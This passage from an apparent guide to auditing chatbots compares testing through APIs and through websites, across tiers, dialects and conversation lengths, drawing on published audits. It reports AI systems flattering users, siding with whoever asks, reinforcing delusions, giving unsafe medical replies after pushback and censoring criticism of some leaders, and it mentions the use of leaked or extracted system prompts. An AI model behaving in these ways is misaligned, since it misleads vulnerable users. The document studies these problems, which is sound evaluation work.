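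The developer's country mattered more, at least for statements about China. Among the models the researchers ran on their own servers, the Chinese ones moderated 36% of these statements and the others 22.3%. Among the models they reached by API, DeepSeek moderated 47.2% and the rest 20.4%. If Lipphardt and colleagues had compared only Chinese open-weight models with only American closed ones, they would have found 36% against 20.4% and might have concluded that open models moderate far more. Without the Chinese models, the gap between open and closed models shrinks to about two percentage points.

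An auditor could easily make this mistake in late 2026, because the highest-scoring open-weight model is Chinese and the best-known closed products are American. The group should include open models from both countries, such as Ergo and Kimi. Distress may be a less political subject than China's government, but the group can't know beforehand that the developer's country won't matter.

Availability can also distort a comparison. The study found the highest average moderation rate in Russia, 33.0% compared with 29.8% overall. But the GPT and Gemini models were unavailable there, leaving only DeepSeek, Claude and Grok. An average that includes Claude 3.5 Haiku and leaves out GPT-4.1 could be high even if no model treated Russian users differently. In their conference slides, Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that location had a small effect and that model choice and query content had the largest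 effects. A group comparing countries or dates should average only the systems it could test in all of them.

The third design compares an open-weight model with itself. The group runs Model C on its own machine and sends the same messages to that copy and to the service that Model C's developer operates. Training could explain a difference in referrals between two different models, but if the weights are identical, the difference must come from chance or from how each side runs the model.

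The DeepSeek V3 part of the moderation study is an example, though its findings are reported inconsistently. According to the abstract, soft moderation was 15.2% higher in relative terms when DeepSeek ran locally, and the conclusion also reports more moderation locally. But in the results section, soft moderation was 26.8% through DeepSeek's API and 23.2% locally. The API rate is also higher in the notes that accompany the published data and in the results for statements about religion in China, where DeepSeek moderated 41.4% through the API and about 24% locally. The detailed figures are more likely to be right, and the abstract probably reverses them. Outright refusals differed little, at 3.5% through the API and 4% locally.

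Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that the online service may have extra safety layers. That is plausible, but their design does not rule out other explanations. They used default settings on both hosts, and the defaults of their own software may differ from DeepSeek's. They sent each statement only once. Up to half of the statements in each set came from a random draw, which may have differed between the two runs. A stricter test would send the same statements to both hosts several times, with every setting the API exposes fixed at the same value.

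Testing a model on a third host can help show whether a restriction is in the weights. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek V3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, using 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model. V3 still gave censored replies, which suggests that part of the behaviour comes from the model itself. Its rate was much lower than R1's, but this is weak evidence that V3 is less censored in general, because the researchers had chosen the prompts for their effect on R1. Almost any other model would appear less censored on them. The group would introduce the same bias if it collected messages that Chatbot A had failed on and then used them to compare A with Model C.

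The timing of the tests also matters. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model was available on Moonshot's API on 23 October 2026, with a promise to release the weights by 4 November. Anyone who tested the model before the weights were released had access only to the company's service, and would need to repeat the API test after the release to compare it with the weights, since the service might have changed by then.

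### Setting up the open model

In each of these designs, four settings on the open model can change the referral count without any retraining.

A chat template is the fixed format that marks where each turn of a conversation begins and ends, and a chat model learns from text in one such format. If auditors paste in a message without the template, the model may ramble or continue the message, and the result will reflect their mistake. Some templates also insert a default system prompt when the user supplies none, so a run "without a system prompt" may in fact have one. Saving the exact text that goes into the model, including the markers, shows whether the template was applied and whether it added a system prompt.

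Numerical precision is the number of bits that store each weight, and it affects how much memory a model needs. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at 8 bits (one byte) each they fill 671 gigabytes. Lipphardt and colleagues used servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips. With the usual 80 gigabytes per chip, one server holds 640 gigabytes, which is too little for the weights alone. At 4 bits the weights take about 336 gigabytes and fit easily. The paper doesn't report whether the researchers compressed the model or spread it over several servers, so compression is another possible reason for the difference between the two hosts. The group should use the precision in which the developer released the model. If it can't afford to, it can send a sample of the messages to a full-precision copy on a rented machine and see whether the count changes.

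Sampling settings control the random choice of each word. The most important is temperature, *T*. The software in effect raises each word's probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model has two possible next words, one with probability 0.45 that leads to a referral and one with probability 0.55 that doesn't. At a temperature of 1, the model makes the referral 45% of the time. At 0.5, the probabilities are squared to give 0.2025 and 0.3025, and the chance of a referral falls to 0.2025 / 0.505, or about 40%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the likelier word and never makes the referral. Researchers often choose zero because it makes results easier to repeat, but here it would hide the fact that the model makes the referral almost half the time at a temperature of 1. The group can't see what temperature Chatbot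 A uses on its website, but it can run Model C at the developer's recommended setting and at one or two others, and report how much the count changes.

The reasoning budget limits how much text a model may produce while reasoning. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three levels: low, medium and max. ChatGPT may switch to a reasoning model when a user is in acute distress, so an open model on its lowest level could be at a disadvantage on those messages. The highest level may not be fair either, if no business would pay for it or wait for the reply. Unless the claim is about the best that Model C can do, the default level is easier to defend, with a second run at the highest level to show how much the budget affects the results. The group should also check the separate limit on total length, because some software counts reasoning towards it, and long reasoning can then cut off the reply before the model gives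 the helpline number.

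## Choosing prompts, users and conversations that represent real use

The group now has four systems ready, but it still plans to send each of them 100 English messages, one per chat, from accounts with no history. Real users differ in what they ask about, how they write, how much the chatbot already knows about them, how long they keep talking and whether they pay. If a system's behavior varies with these differences, its overall score depends on the mix of conversations in the test.

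### How the mix can reverse a ranking

Suppose System A gives no referral in 2% of short conversations and 12% of long ones, while System B gives none in 4% and 6%. (These two are separate from the group's Chatbots A and B.) The overall failure rate is each rate multiplied by the share of conversations it applies to, added together:

| Mix of conversations | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% short, 10% long | 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3.0% | 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 6% = 4.2% |
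| Half short, half long | 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 7.0% | 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 6% = 5.0% |

System A looks better with the first mix and System B with the second. They tie at 4.5% when a quarter of conversations are long.

Statisticians call this recalculation reweighting. It works only if the auditor reports a separate rate for each kind of conversation. It also needs a realistic mix of conversations, which usually only the provider can measure. Here the mix should reflect distressed users, who may well talk for longer than people who want a recipe. The group may have to report the tie point and let readers judge which side of it real use falls on.

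Reweighting can't correct for a type of conversation that auditors never tested. If the group had tested only short conversations, and a tenth of real ones were long, System A's overall failure rate could be anything from 1.8% (if it never failed in long conversations) to 11.8% (if it always did).

### Long conversations and gradual disclosure

Real models have shown a similar reversal. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend, over 21 messages. The user also gives five hints of trouble, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well". In one version all five hints come in the last message, and in the other one hint comes every fifth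 message. Two of the support workers set the response they would expect, which ranged from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside.

When the hints came together, GPT-5.5 met the standard in 59% of conversations and DeepSeek V4 in 39%. When the hints were spread out, GPT-5.5 fell to 3% and DeepSeek V4 to 6%. Claude Opus 5 dropped much less, from 97% to 87%. By the same arithmetic as before, DeepSeek would lead GPT-5.5 overall only if more than about 87% of users revealed their troubles gradually. DeepSeek's three-point lead with spread-out hints is uncertain because the test had just nine scenarios, but GPT-5.5 clearly lost its 20-point advantage.

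Both versions have the same number of messages, so the drop comes from spreading out the hints, not from length. The figures cover only the reply to the last message, so a model that suggested seeing a doctor at message 11 but didn't repeat the suggestion at message 21 would count as falling short.

Other studies find changes within two or three turns. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested 4,000 conversations with users who said they meant to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% at the first turn and 63.0% at the second. One model gave unsafe first replies less often than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%). But when its first reply was safe, it later gave an unsafe one 96.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. A single-message test would have ranked these two models in the wrong order for users who ask follow-up questions.

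Test results also depend on what the user says next. In Mock, Chen and colleagues' *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which covers 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbot models, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when teenagers pushed back on an answer. The group could add a second message to each of its tests, such as "I don't want to talk to a stranger", and count how often the chatbot still makes the referral. Much longer tests are harder to run on a website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which used 20-turn conversations, describes work through chat interfaces as difficult and costly.

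### Topic and language

Changing the person named in a prompt can turn an answer into a refusal. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a study of 10 commercial models by the quasi-independent Meta Oversight Board. Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles, but declined to write one criticising Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. An auditor who asked only about American and British leaders could have concluded that Claude would criticise anyone in power.

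The same article describes a separate study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It said in English that China generally isn't considered one, but in Chinese it said that the answer depends on the definition of democracy. If the group also tested its systems in Spanish, it would have to translate its messages and decide whether an American helpline that answers only in English counts as help.

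### Dialect, typos and Amazon's shopping chatbot

Dialects within one language can matter as well. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested whether Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app, works equally well for people who write in different dialects of English. They started with questions that Amazon had suggested to shoppers or said shoppers were asking. They then rewrote these questions in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English using Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules recorded by linguists.

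The researchers also made each version less formal in steps, first removing capital letters, then removing punctuation, and finally adding typos. With the standard American originals, this produced 720 prompts, or 30 for each combination of dialect and formality. They typed the prompts into the app by hand, using a new account and clearing the history each time. Repeating a prompt consistently gave the same reply, so they sent each one once. They marked a reply as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked the information, and as incorrect if the reply was wrong or did not address the question.

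Rufus gave significantly more incorrect replies to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard English, and typos made the problem worse. Much of the problem came from the omission of "is" or "are", which is common in African American and Singaporean English. When a question about a particular product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly 6 times out of 108 (6%). When the question omitted it, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus failed 25 times out of 36 (69%) and searched for other products instead. Amazon could probably fix this, but a test written entirely in standard English would have missed it.

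The results for the other dialects are harder to interpret. Multi-VALUE covers far fewer features of Chicano English than of Appalachian English, and it left many of the Chicano prompts unchanged, so finding little difference for that dialect is weak evidence that Chicano users get equal service. The program also changes mainly grammar, not vocabulary. Harvey and colleagues note that prompts made this way can show bias against text in a dialect, but not directly against the people who speak it.

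They then built a copy of Rufus that software could query quickly. Amazon's own model is private, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with a system prompt from the web that someone claimed to have extracted from Rufus. They sent the copy 1,620 prompts. Because it had no access to Amazon's product pages, they could score only whether its responses were unsure. On prompts given to both, the copy and the real Rufus agreed on this measure over 90% of the time. The copy also gave unsure responses more often to prompts in the minority dialects.

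That agreement means less if unsure replies are rare, because two systems that were each unsure at random 5% of the time would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 90.5%, of prompts. The copy also couldn't reproduce the audit's main finding, because that finding concerned incorrect answers. A copy like this may be useful for finding prompts to test on the real product, but it doesn't replace a manual audit. Harvey and colleagues recommend checking any copy against a small manual audit.

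With little extra work, the group could adapt the method by sending each distress message a second time in lower case, without punctuation and with a few typos. If referrals fall, the tidy messages were too easy a test.

### Accounts with a history

Standard tests use stateless calls, in which the model has no memory of earlier exchanges. To measure the effect of this, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Each user pasted 13 questions into their own account and copied the answers back. The researchers also sent the questions to the same two models through the API. When a question asked for five companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of the answers from the API but 35% of those from users' accounts.

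Personalisation probably explains some of that gap, but the experiment can't show how much because the API calls also lacked the websites' hidden instructions. Testing new accounts on the same websites would have helped separate the two causes.

*Personalization Double Binds* by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, a fuller report of the field study, found that ChatGPT recommended a dating app for queer people to 14 of 77 queer participants, while the API never named one. But of the 60 people to whom ChatGPT recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, only two were queer men, so some of the extra variety may have had little to do with who was asking.

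*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of conversation history better, because it tests the same models on the same requests with and without that history. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot built by the researchers, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice and measured how often the replies were overly agreeable. Adding a short user profile drawn from the history raised this rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. For Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, the profile had no significant effect, but the full history raised the rate by 25%. Even an artificial history unrelated to the user raised it by 15%, so part of the effect may come from placing a long text before the question.

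This may not carry over to referrals, but a chatbot that has become more agreeable might go along with a user who has spent weeks saying that therapy is useless. The group could write a few such histories and put them before its messages to Models C and D. For Chatbots A and B, it would have to build up the history through the website, because the provider decides what the chatbot remembers.

### Legal advice from free and paid models

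*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent audit to cover both closed and open-weight models in one professional field. In the United States, people who aren't lawyers may give general legal information but generally may not apply the law to someone's particular situation. The researchers wanted to know how often chatbots apply the law in this way.

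The researchers collected 65 cases from 33 state and federal courts in which a judge had ruled on whether someone had practised law without a licence. The cases concerned immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. From each case, the researchers wrote a first-person account of the client's problem and three requests for the kind of help that the court had reserved for lawyers. They put these to the chatbot over three turns. They also wrote scoring rules for each request, based on the judge's reasoning.

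The audit covered 23 models. The researchers used APIs to test six closed models: the default free model and the top paid model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 17 were open-weight models with over a million downloads each, released between October 2023 and June 2026. The researchers ran all but one of these on university computers. Each model went through 65 cases of three turns each, three times with the user's location stated and three times without, which gave 26,910 replies in total.

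Overall, 58.4% of replies contained legal advice. Rates ranged from 20.3% for Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, both open-weight models. Stating the user's location increased the rate for 21 of the 23 models, by a median of 4.4 percentage points.

Replies referred the user to a lawyer or other expert source of help 81.0% of the time, but the rate fell after the first turn for 22 of the 23 models, by a median of 12.6 points. Escher and colleagues attribute this to the longer conversation. But each turn made a different request, which could also explain the drop, and a chatbot that had already recommended a lawyer might not repeat the advice. Sending the second request first in some conversations would test whether the different requests explain the drop.

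They also found that newer models gave significantly more legal advice. The decline in referrals is less certain, with a one-tailed *p*-value of 0.077 (if there were no real trend, a decline at least this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time). All six closed models were current products and all the older models were open-weight, so some of the change over time could be due to differences between closed and open-weight models.

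The 58.4% figure describes replies to requests the researchers wrote specifically to elicit legal advice, so it does not measure how often ordinary legal questions get such advice. Escher and colleagues acknowledge that real users would probably phrase their requests differently. Users may also leave things out. A personal injury lawyer who reviewed some of the transcripts said that clients tend to concentrate on broken bones, and criticised chatbots for not asking about neurological injuries.

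One stated limit is that testing through APIs can't show how often people get such advice in the products. The safety systems around a closed model can also change even when the test uses a dated snapshot of it. The judges' reasoning concerned human advisers, and courts might treat software differently. Another model classified the replies, and it agreed with the human experts less closely than the experts agreed with each other.

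This audit also has some of the best evidence on subscription tiers. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top paid model, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, the default for free users. Escher and colleagues link this to Anthropic's decision to remove legal advice from the hazards in its published guidelines for Claude, though they accept that the models differ in other ways. Whatever the cause, auditors who tested only the free model would learn little about what paying users receive.

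Paid models aren't reliably more cautious or more helpful than free ones. In the study by Peart and colleagues, when the hints were spread out, the paid Claude Opus 5 met the support workers' standard in 87% of conversations and the free Claude Sonnet 5 in 59%. But GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, which the researchers also counted as paid, met it in only 3%, less than the free DeepSeek V4. Both studies used APIs, so they compared the models offered in each tier, not the subscriptions themselves. The two studies also used different Claude models to represent free access in the same summer, which suggests that an auditor should record what a free account actually shows.

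Many audits cover only one tier. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of what commercial AI agents remember about users, lists paid versions as future work. When Wang and colleagues compared APIs with websites, they used a business plan for ChatGPT and individual subscriptions for Claude and Gemini. Because the plans differed, they did not compare the providers with one another. The group should also avoid comparing providers unless it can match the tiers.

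### Where the prompts come from

The group could take its messages from a public benchmark, from logs of real conversations, from experts or from simulated users.

Public datasets are cheap and let other researchers repeat the test, but people may have written the text for another purpose. Harvey and colleagues examined a dataset, used in earlier audits, that pairs tweets in African American English with crowd workers' "translations" into standard English. In more than 10% of pairs, the original contained more swear words than its translation. A model that reacts badly to swearing would then appear biased against the dialect.

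Logs contain what people really typed to a chatbot. But WildChat, a widely used public collection of logs, averages only 2.5 turns per user, according to Jain and colleagues, so it offers little evidence about long conversations. People in serious trouble may not want to share their chats, and Escher and colleagues point out that collecting transcripts from immigrants, for example, could put them at risk. Logs are also hard to replay, because the user's second message responds to what the original chatbot said and may make no sense after a different reply.

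Experts can script situations that are missing from logs, and every system then receives the same messages, but a scripted user can't react to the replies. When a model in the study by Peart and colleagues asked how the user was feeling, the next scripted message carried on with the task. All nine scenarios also used the voice of the same young English speaker.

A simulated user, played by another model, can react to the chatbot's replies. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main simulated user, for conversations of up to 10 turns. That model was also one of the nine chatbots under test, so in some conversations it played both user and chatbot. Because the simulated user adapts to each chatbot, two systems no longer face the same test. *MemAudit* (2026), which tests the memory of AI agents with artificial users, describes the control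 they give as an advantage but notes that its American profiles don't cover multilingual or very private people. Simulations can also exaggerate how much recommendations vary. When Wang, Ho and Koyejo gave the model a written profile of the user, its recommendations tended to vary even more than they did with real accounts. They still recommend simulated users, provided that researchers calibrate them against field data.

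The group could reasonably compromise by having clinicians write the core messages, using logs to correct the phrasing, and using simulated users only for a smaller set of long conversations. It should report results for each source separately.

Any prompt that has been public for long may also be in a model's training data, which is called contamination. Suppose 30 of the group's 100 messages come from a public dataset, and a chatbot has learned the approved reply to every one. If it gives a referral for 80% of the other 70, its score is 30 + 56 = 86, six points higher than it would be without contamination.

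Escher and colleagues found in pilot tests that some chatbots recognised the court cases and named them. The researchers therefore replaced names and addresses, shifted dates, and changed sums of money to between half and twice the original. They kept the state the same because the applicable law depends on it. These changes make the cases harder to recognise, but the underlying stories are the same, and a future model may be trained on the new benchmark.

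The group can search training data for its messages only where that data is open, as Olmo 3's is, and a search for exact wording would miss paraphrases. For its two commercial chatbots and two open-weight models, it can only look for indirect signs that they were trained on the messages. It could write a new version of each public message, with the same problem in different words, and compare the scores. If a system gives 28 referrals for the 30 old messages and 20 for the new ones, training on the old messages is a likely explanation, but the new ones may be harder. Running both sets on Olmo 3, after checking that neither appears in its training data, would give some idea of the difference in difficulty.

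## Testing through the API or through the chat interface

The group can test Chatbot A by typing messages into A's website, as ordinary users do, or by writing a short program that sends them to A's model through the API. The program takes far less effort because it can send thousands of messages overnight, while on the website somebody has to open a new chat, choose the model, enter the message and save everything that appears, a hundred times over. The API also lets the group write the system prompt, repeat the test later with the same settings and, often, set the temperature.

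Software can operate the website too, though some providers' terms restrict this. Wang and colleagues built a tool that does so for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, so one pass through their 1,458 prompts takes about 29 hours. The tool types each prompt instead of pasting it, because one of the websites turned long pasted text into a file attachment. Someone who pastes prompts by hand could have the same problem without noticing.

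So most outside testing uses the API, while most people only ever use the website or app.

### How companies have answered API-based audits

*The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*, a 2024 article by the investigative news site Proof News, gives an early example of the problem. Its reporter asked Claude whether climate change is a hoax. Through the API, Claude replied that there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides", while the chatbot at claude.ai firmly rejected the idea. Single replies can differ by chance, but the reporter saw similar differences on other questions, such as whether electric or petrol cars are better for the environment.

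Proof News had already published an investigation into wrong answers that AI models gave to voters. Some of the companies tried to dismiss it because the testers had used APIs. Anthropic and Meta said their chatbots had election safeguards that their APIs did not. Google said it builds guardrails into both.

OpenAI made a similar objection in October 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had audited replies about self-harm and judged 63 of 120 from GPT-5 harmful, compared with 52 of 120 from GPT-4o. According to Futurism, OpenAI replied that the study had used the API and did not reflect an early October update to GPT-5 or new product measures such as automatic routing to safer models.

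Testing through the API may miss safeguards on OpenAI's own website. This is a good objection to the claim that ChatGPT gives its users harmful replies half the time, but it doesn't affect a claim about the API, which is a product in its own right. A business that builds a chatbot on the API may get few of those safeguards. The objection also depends on the website being safer, which a company could check by sending the auditor's prompts through both the website and the API.

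The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tests chatbots for online harms through both the API and the website, which it treats as two separate systems. It interprets the difference in results as the safety that the consumer product adds. That is reasonable if both routes lead to the same model, but outsiders can't confirm that they do. The website could also turn out to be less safe than the API.

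### The same prompts by both routes

Wang and colleagues carried out the first large controlled comparison of the API and the chat interface. Between March and May 2026, they tested seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant, GPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes. They sent every prompt to every system five times through the website and five times through the API, which produced about 102,000 replies.

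The researchers tried to remove every difference they could control between the two routes. Their software waited until all the browsers and API connections were ready, then submitted each prompt to all of them within seconds, so that an update was unlikely to affect only one route. They used fresh browsers with memory off, switched off tools, reduced the web replies to plain text, and scored both sets of replies with the same software. They couldn't switch off Gemini's web search, so on both routes they began each Gemini prompt by asking it not to search.

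The prompts came from nine benchmarks. These are the average scores of the seven systems, in per cent:

| Benchmark | What it tests | API | Website | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 98.7 | 97.0 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 94.4 | 93.5 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of academic subjects | 94.7 | 93.2 | 1.5 |
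| TruthfulQA | Resisting common misconceptions | 92.0 | 89.1 | 2.9 |
| WinoGrande | Common sense about who or what a sentence means | 93.8 | 88.5 | 5.3 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 93.3 | 91.1 | 2.2 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert facts | 49.9 | 46.0 | 3.9 |
| AITA | Not siding with whoever is asking | 79.1 | 67.2 | 11.9 |

The API scored 3.4 points higher than the chat interface on average. The 95% confidence interval is 1.2 to 5.6 points if the nine benchmarks are treated as a sample of a wider range of possible tests, and 2.8 to 3.6 points for these nine alone.

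The gap also varied a lot. The API scored higher in 52 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, the website scored higher in seven, and they tied in four. Without AITA, the average gap would be about 2.4 points.

AITA is the benchmark most like the group's audit, because it tests how a chatbot treats a person who brings it a problem. It uses 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, each paired with a second version that puts the writer in the wrong. A system fails a pair if it takes the writer's side in both versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 72.6% of pairs through the API but only 44.2% on the website. An auditor who used only the API would have judged the chatbot far less sycophantic than it is on the website. For referrals, the website could easily do better than the API, since companies add crisis features to their websites.

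Replies were also less consistent on the website. Wang and colleagues measured retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same item are both right or both wrong, at 96.9% through the API and 94.8% on the website. This is partly the same finding as the gap in accuracy, because if the website sometimes fails an item that the API always gets right, both its accuracy and its agreement fall.

### When the ranking changes

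The researchers ranked the seven systems on each benchmark, once by API score and once by website score. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For seven systems without ties, the correlation equals 1 − *D*/56, where *D* is the sum of the squared changes in rank.

On BBQ, for example, GPT 5.3 Instant ranked sixth through the API and first on the website. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last both times, and the other five systems each dropped one place. *D* is therefore 25 + 5 = 30, and the correlation is 1 − 30/56, or 0.46.

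The average over the nine benchmarks was 0.52. The value was lowest where the systems had similar scores, as on MMLU (0.11), where all scored between about 92% and 96%. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. A reader can therefore infer little about the website from an API ranking when the systems are close, though the ranking may still separate a very good system from a very bad one.

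Some of this reshuffling may be due to chance, which can reorder systems when their scores are close. Comparing two sets of API runs would show how much reordering chance alone produces. The subscriptions also differed between providers, which could partly explain a change in the order of a ChatGPT model and a Claude model.

Reversals between models from the same provider avoid that second problem. On BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API (92.4% to 87.3%) but slightly lower on the website (88.3% to 89.0%). Haiku's lead on the website is about one question in 133, so it is safer to say that Sonnet's advantage disappeared.

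### Trying to imitate the website through the API

Auditors would have little need to test the website if they could copy its settings into an API request. Wang and colleagues tried this with the system prompt, the most obvious difference between the website and the API. For five of the systems, they added publicly circulating versions of the prompt to the API requests.

This lowered retest agreement from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the website's 94.8%, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

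It did not do the same for accuracy. The researchers report that the average gap, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Their detailed results for the same 45 combinations imply smaller averages, about 3.8 points without the prompt and 4.2 with it. Neither pair of figures shows a useful improvement.

The results for single systems show why the average hardly moved:

- GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 84.8% on AITA through the API and 75.6% on the website. With the prompt, its API score fell to 73.4%, close to the website's.
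- Gemini 3 Flash Fast scored 85.8% and 66.8%. The prompt took it to 55.9%, well past the website.
- Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.2% and 68.1%. The prompt raised its score to 88.0%, so the gap grew.

The researchers warn that the circulating prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so this test can't show what the real prompts would do. It does show that pasting a leaked prompt into an API request is not a reliable substitute for testing the website.

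They also varied temperature and a related sampling setting, and found no significant change in accuracy. Changing the reasoning budget made a significant difference of 2.2 points in one of eight tests. But these tests covered only BBQ and HellaSwag, with three runs of each setting. Claude Sonnet's score on HellaSwag varied by 4.2 points between reasoning budgets, more than the average gap between routes, and the test was too small to show whether that variation was due to chance. Nobody varied these settings on AITA or WinoGrande, where the gaps between routes were largest.

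### How much weight the figures can bear

The main uncertainty is whether the API and the chat interface used the same model. Wang and colleagues could only match each name on the website to the closest name in the API documentation, so some of the gap could come from different model versions rather than the software around the model.

The gap may also be larger or smaller for free users than for the ChatGPT Enterprise accounts the researchers used. All the prompts were benchmark questions, many of them multiple choice. People seldom ask a chatbot questions in that format, and the hidden parts of a product may affect ordinary conversations differently.

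The abstract says that switching from the API to the website can lower performance as much as "downgrading a full model version". This claim is based on two averages, a 5.0-point gap between the API and the website for GPT 5.4 Thinking and a 4.5-point difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API with reasoning switched off.

The average gap between API and chat interface scores can depend on whether the direction of each gap is counted, because gaps in opposite directions then partly or fully cancel. For GPT 5.3 Instant, the gap averages 2.0 points with direction and 3.9 without. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the two averages are the same size because the API scored higher on all nine benchmarks.

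"Downgrading" is still the wrong word because the newer version scored 1.3 points lower on average than the older one, so moving back a version would have raised the score. The gap between the API and the chat interface was also larger than the gap between versions on only four of the nine benchmarks, so the two gaps can fairly be called similar in size.

The paper also has two inconsistencies. In the main results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores about 93% on BBQ through the website, but in a check on whether accounts differed, Claude Sonnet scores about 84%. The paper doesn't explain this nine-point difference, which is far larger than the 1.5-point gap it reports between the API and the website for Sonnet on BBQ. The methods section describes a new chat for every prompt, but an appendix describes the BBQ prompts as run one after another in a single session. The second inconsistency probably had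 little effect, because the researchers repeated part of the test with separate chats and got similar scores. The broad finding doesn't depend on one system or benchmark, but readers should be wary of relying on any single figure.

### Long conversations with ChatGPT

The benchmark questions needed only one reply, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the API and the chat interface in long conversations. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, played users who were drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with 14 for each combination of model (ChatGPT-4o or ChatGPT-5) and interface. For the chat interface tests, research assistants copied each message across by hand.

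Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as pointing the user to outside help. They rated each instance from 1 to 3. The scores below are the totals per reply, averaged over the conversations:

| | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, website | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
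| Helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referrals to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website. ChatGPT-5 showed slightly more harmful and less helpful behaviour on the website than through the API. An auditor who used only the API would have seen referrals rise from almost nothing in ChatGPT-4o to 1.50 in ChatGPT-5. On the website, where people talk to ChatGPT, the two models scored almost the same.

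With 14 conversations in each group, some of these differences could be chance. The gap in harmful behaviour for ChatGPT-5 is 0.31, well within the margin of error. Its gap in helpful behaviour is 1.83, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the two groups are independent, so the true gap could be zero. There is stronger evidence that switching from the API to the website affected the two models differently. It lowered helpful behaviour by 1.83 for ChatGPT-5 and raised it by 2.10 for the other model. The difference between those effects is 3.93, about three times its standard error. An auditor therefore can't measure the gap for one model and use it to correct the results for another.

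The gap also changed during the conversations. ChatGPT-4o initially showed far more delusion reinforcement and escalation through the API than through the chat interface, but the results had converged after about turn 15. A five-turn test would have found a larger gap than a test of the final replies.

The API requests in these conversations went through OpenRouter, an intermediary that some other audits also use, so another company's software could have affected the results. The simulated user also reacted to each reply, so a small early difference could make two conversations diverge, and the final gap includes the effect of those reactions.

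The study also compared results between dates. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour when tested through the API with the original version of the same benchmark. When the researchers used the same endpoint in early October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar factor. ChatGPT-4o's results had hardly changed, which makes it less likely that a difference in the test set-up caused the reversal.

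OpenAI probably changed the model behind the API endpoint in October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model that was meant to improve replies to people in distress, and the endpoint was supposed to follow whichever version ChatGPT was using. On a deliberately difficult set of mental health tests, the share of replies that met OpenAI's safety policy rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI published the addendum on 27 October, so researchers who tested the endpoint early that month could not have read about the change beforehand.

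Researchers comparing the API with the chat interface should test both at the same time. If the group had tested ChatGPT's website in August and its API in October, it would have mistaken the effect of the update for a difference between the website and the API.

### What neither route shows

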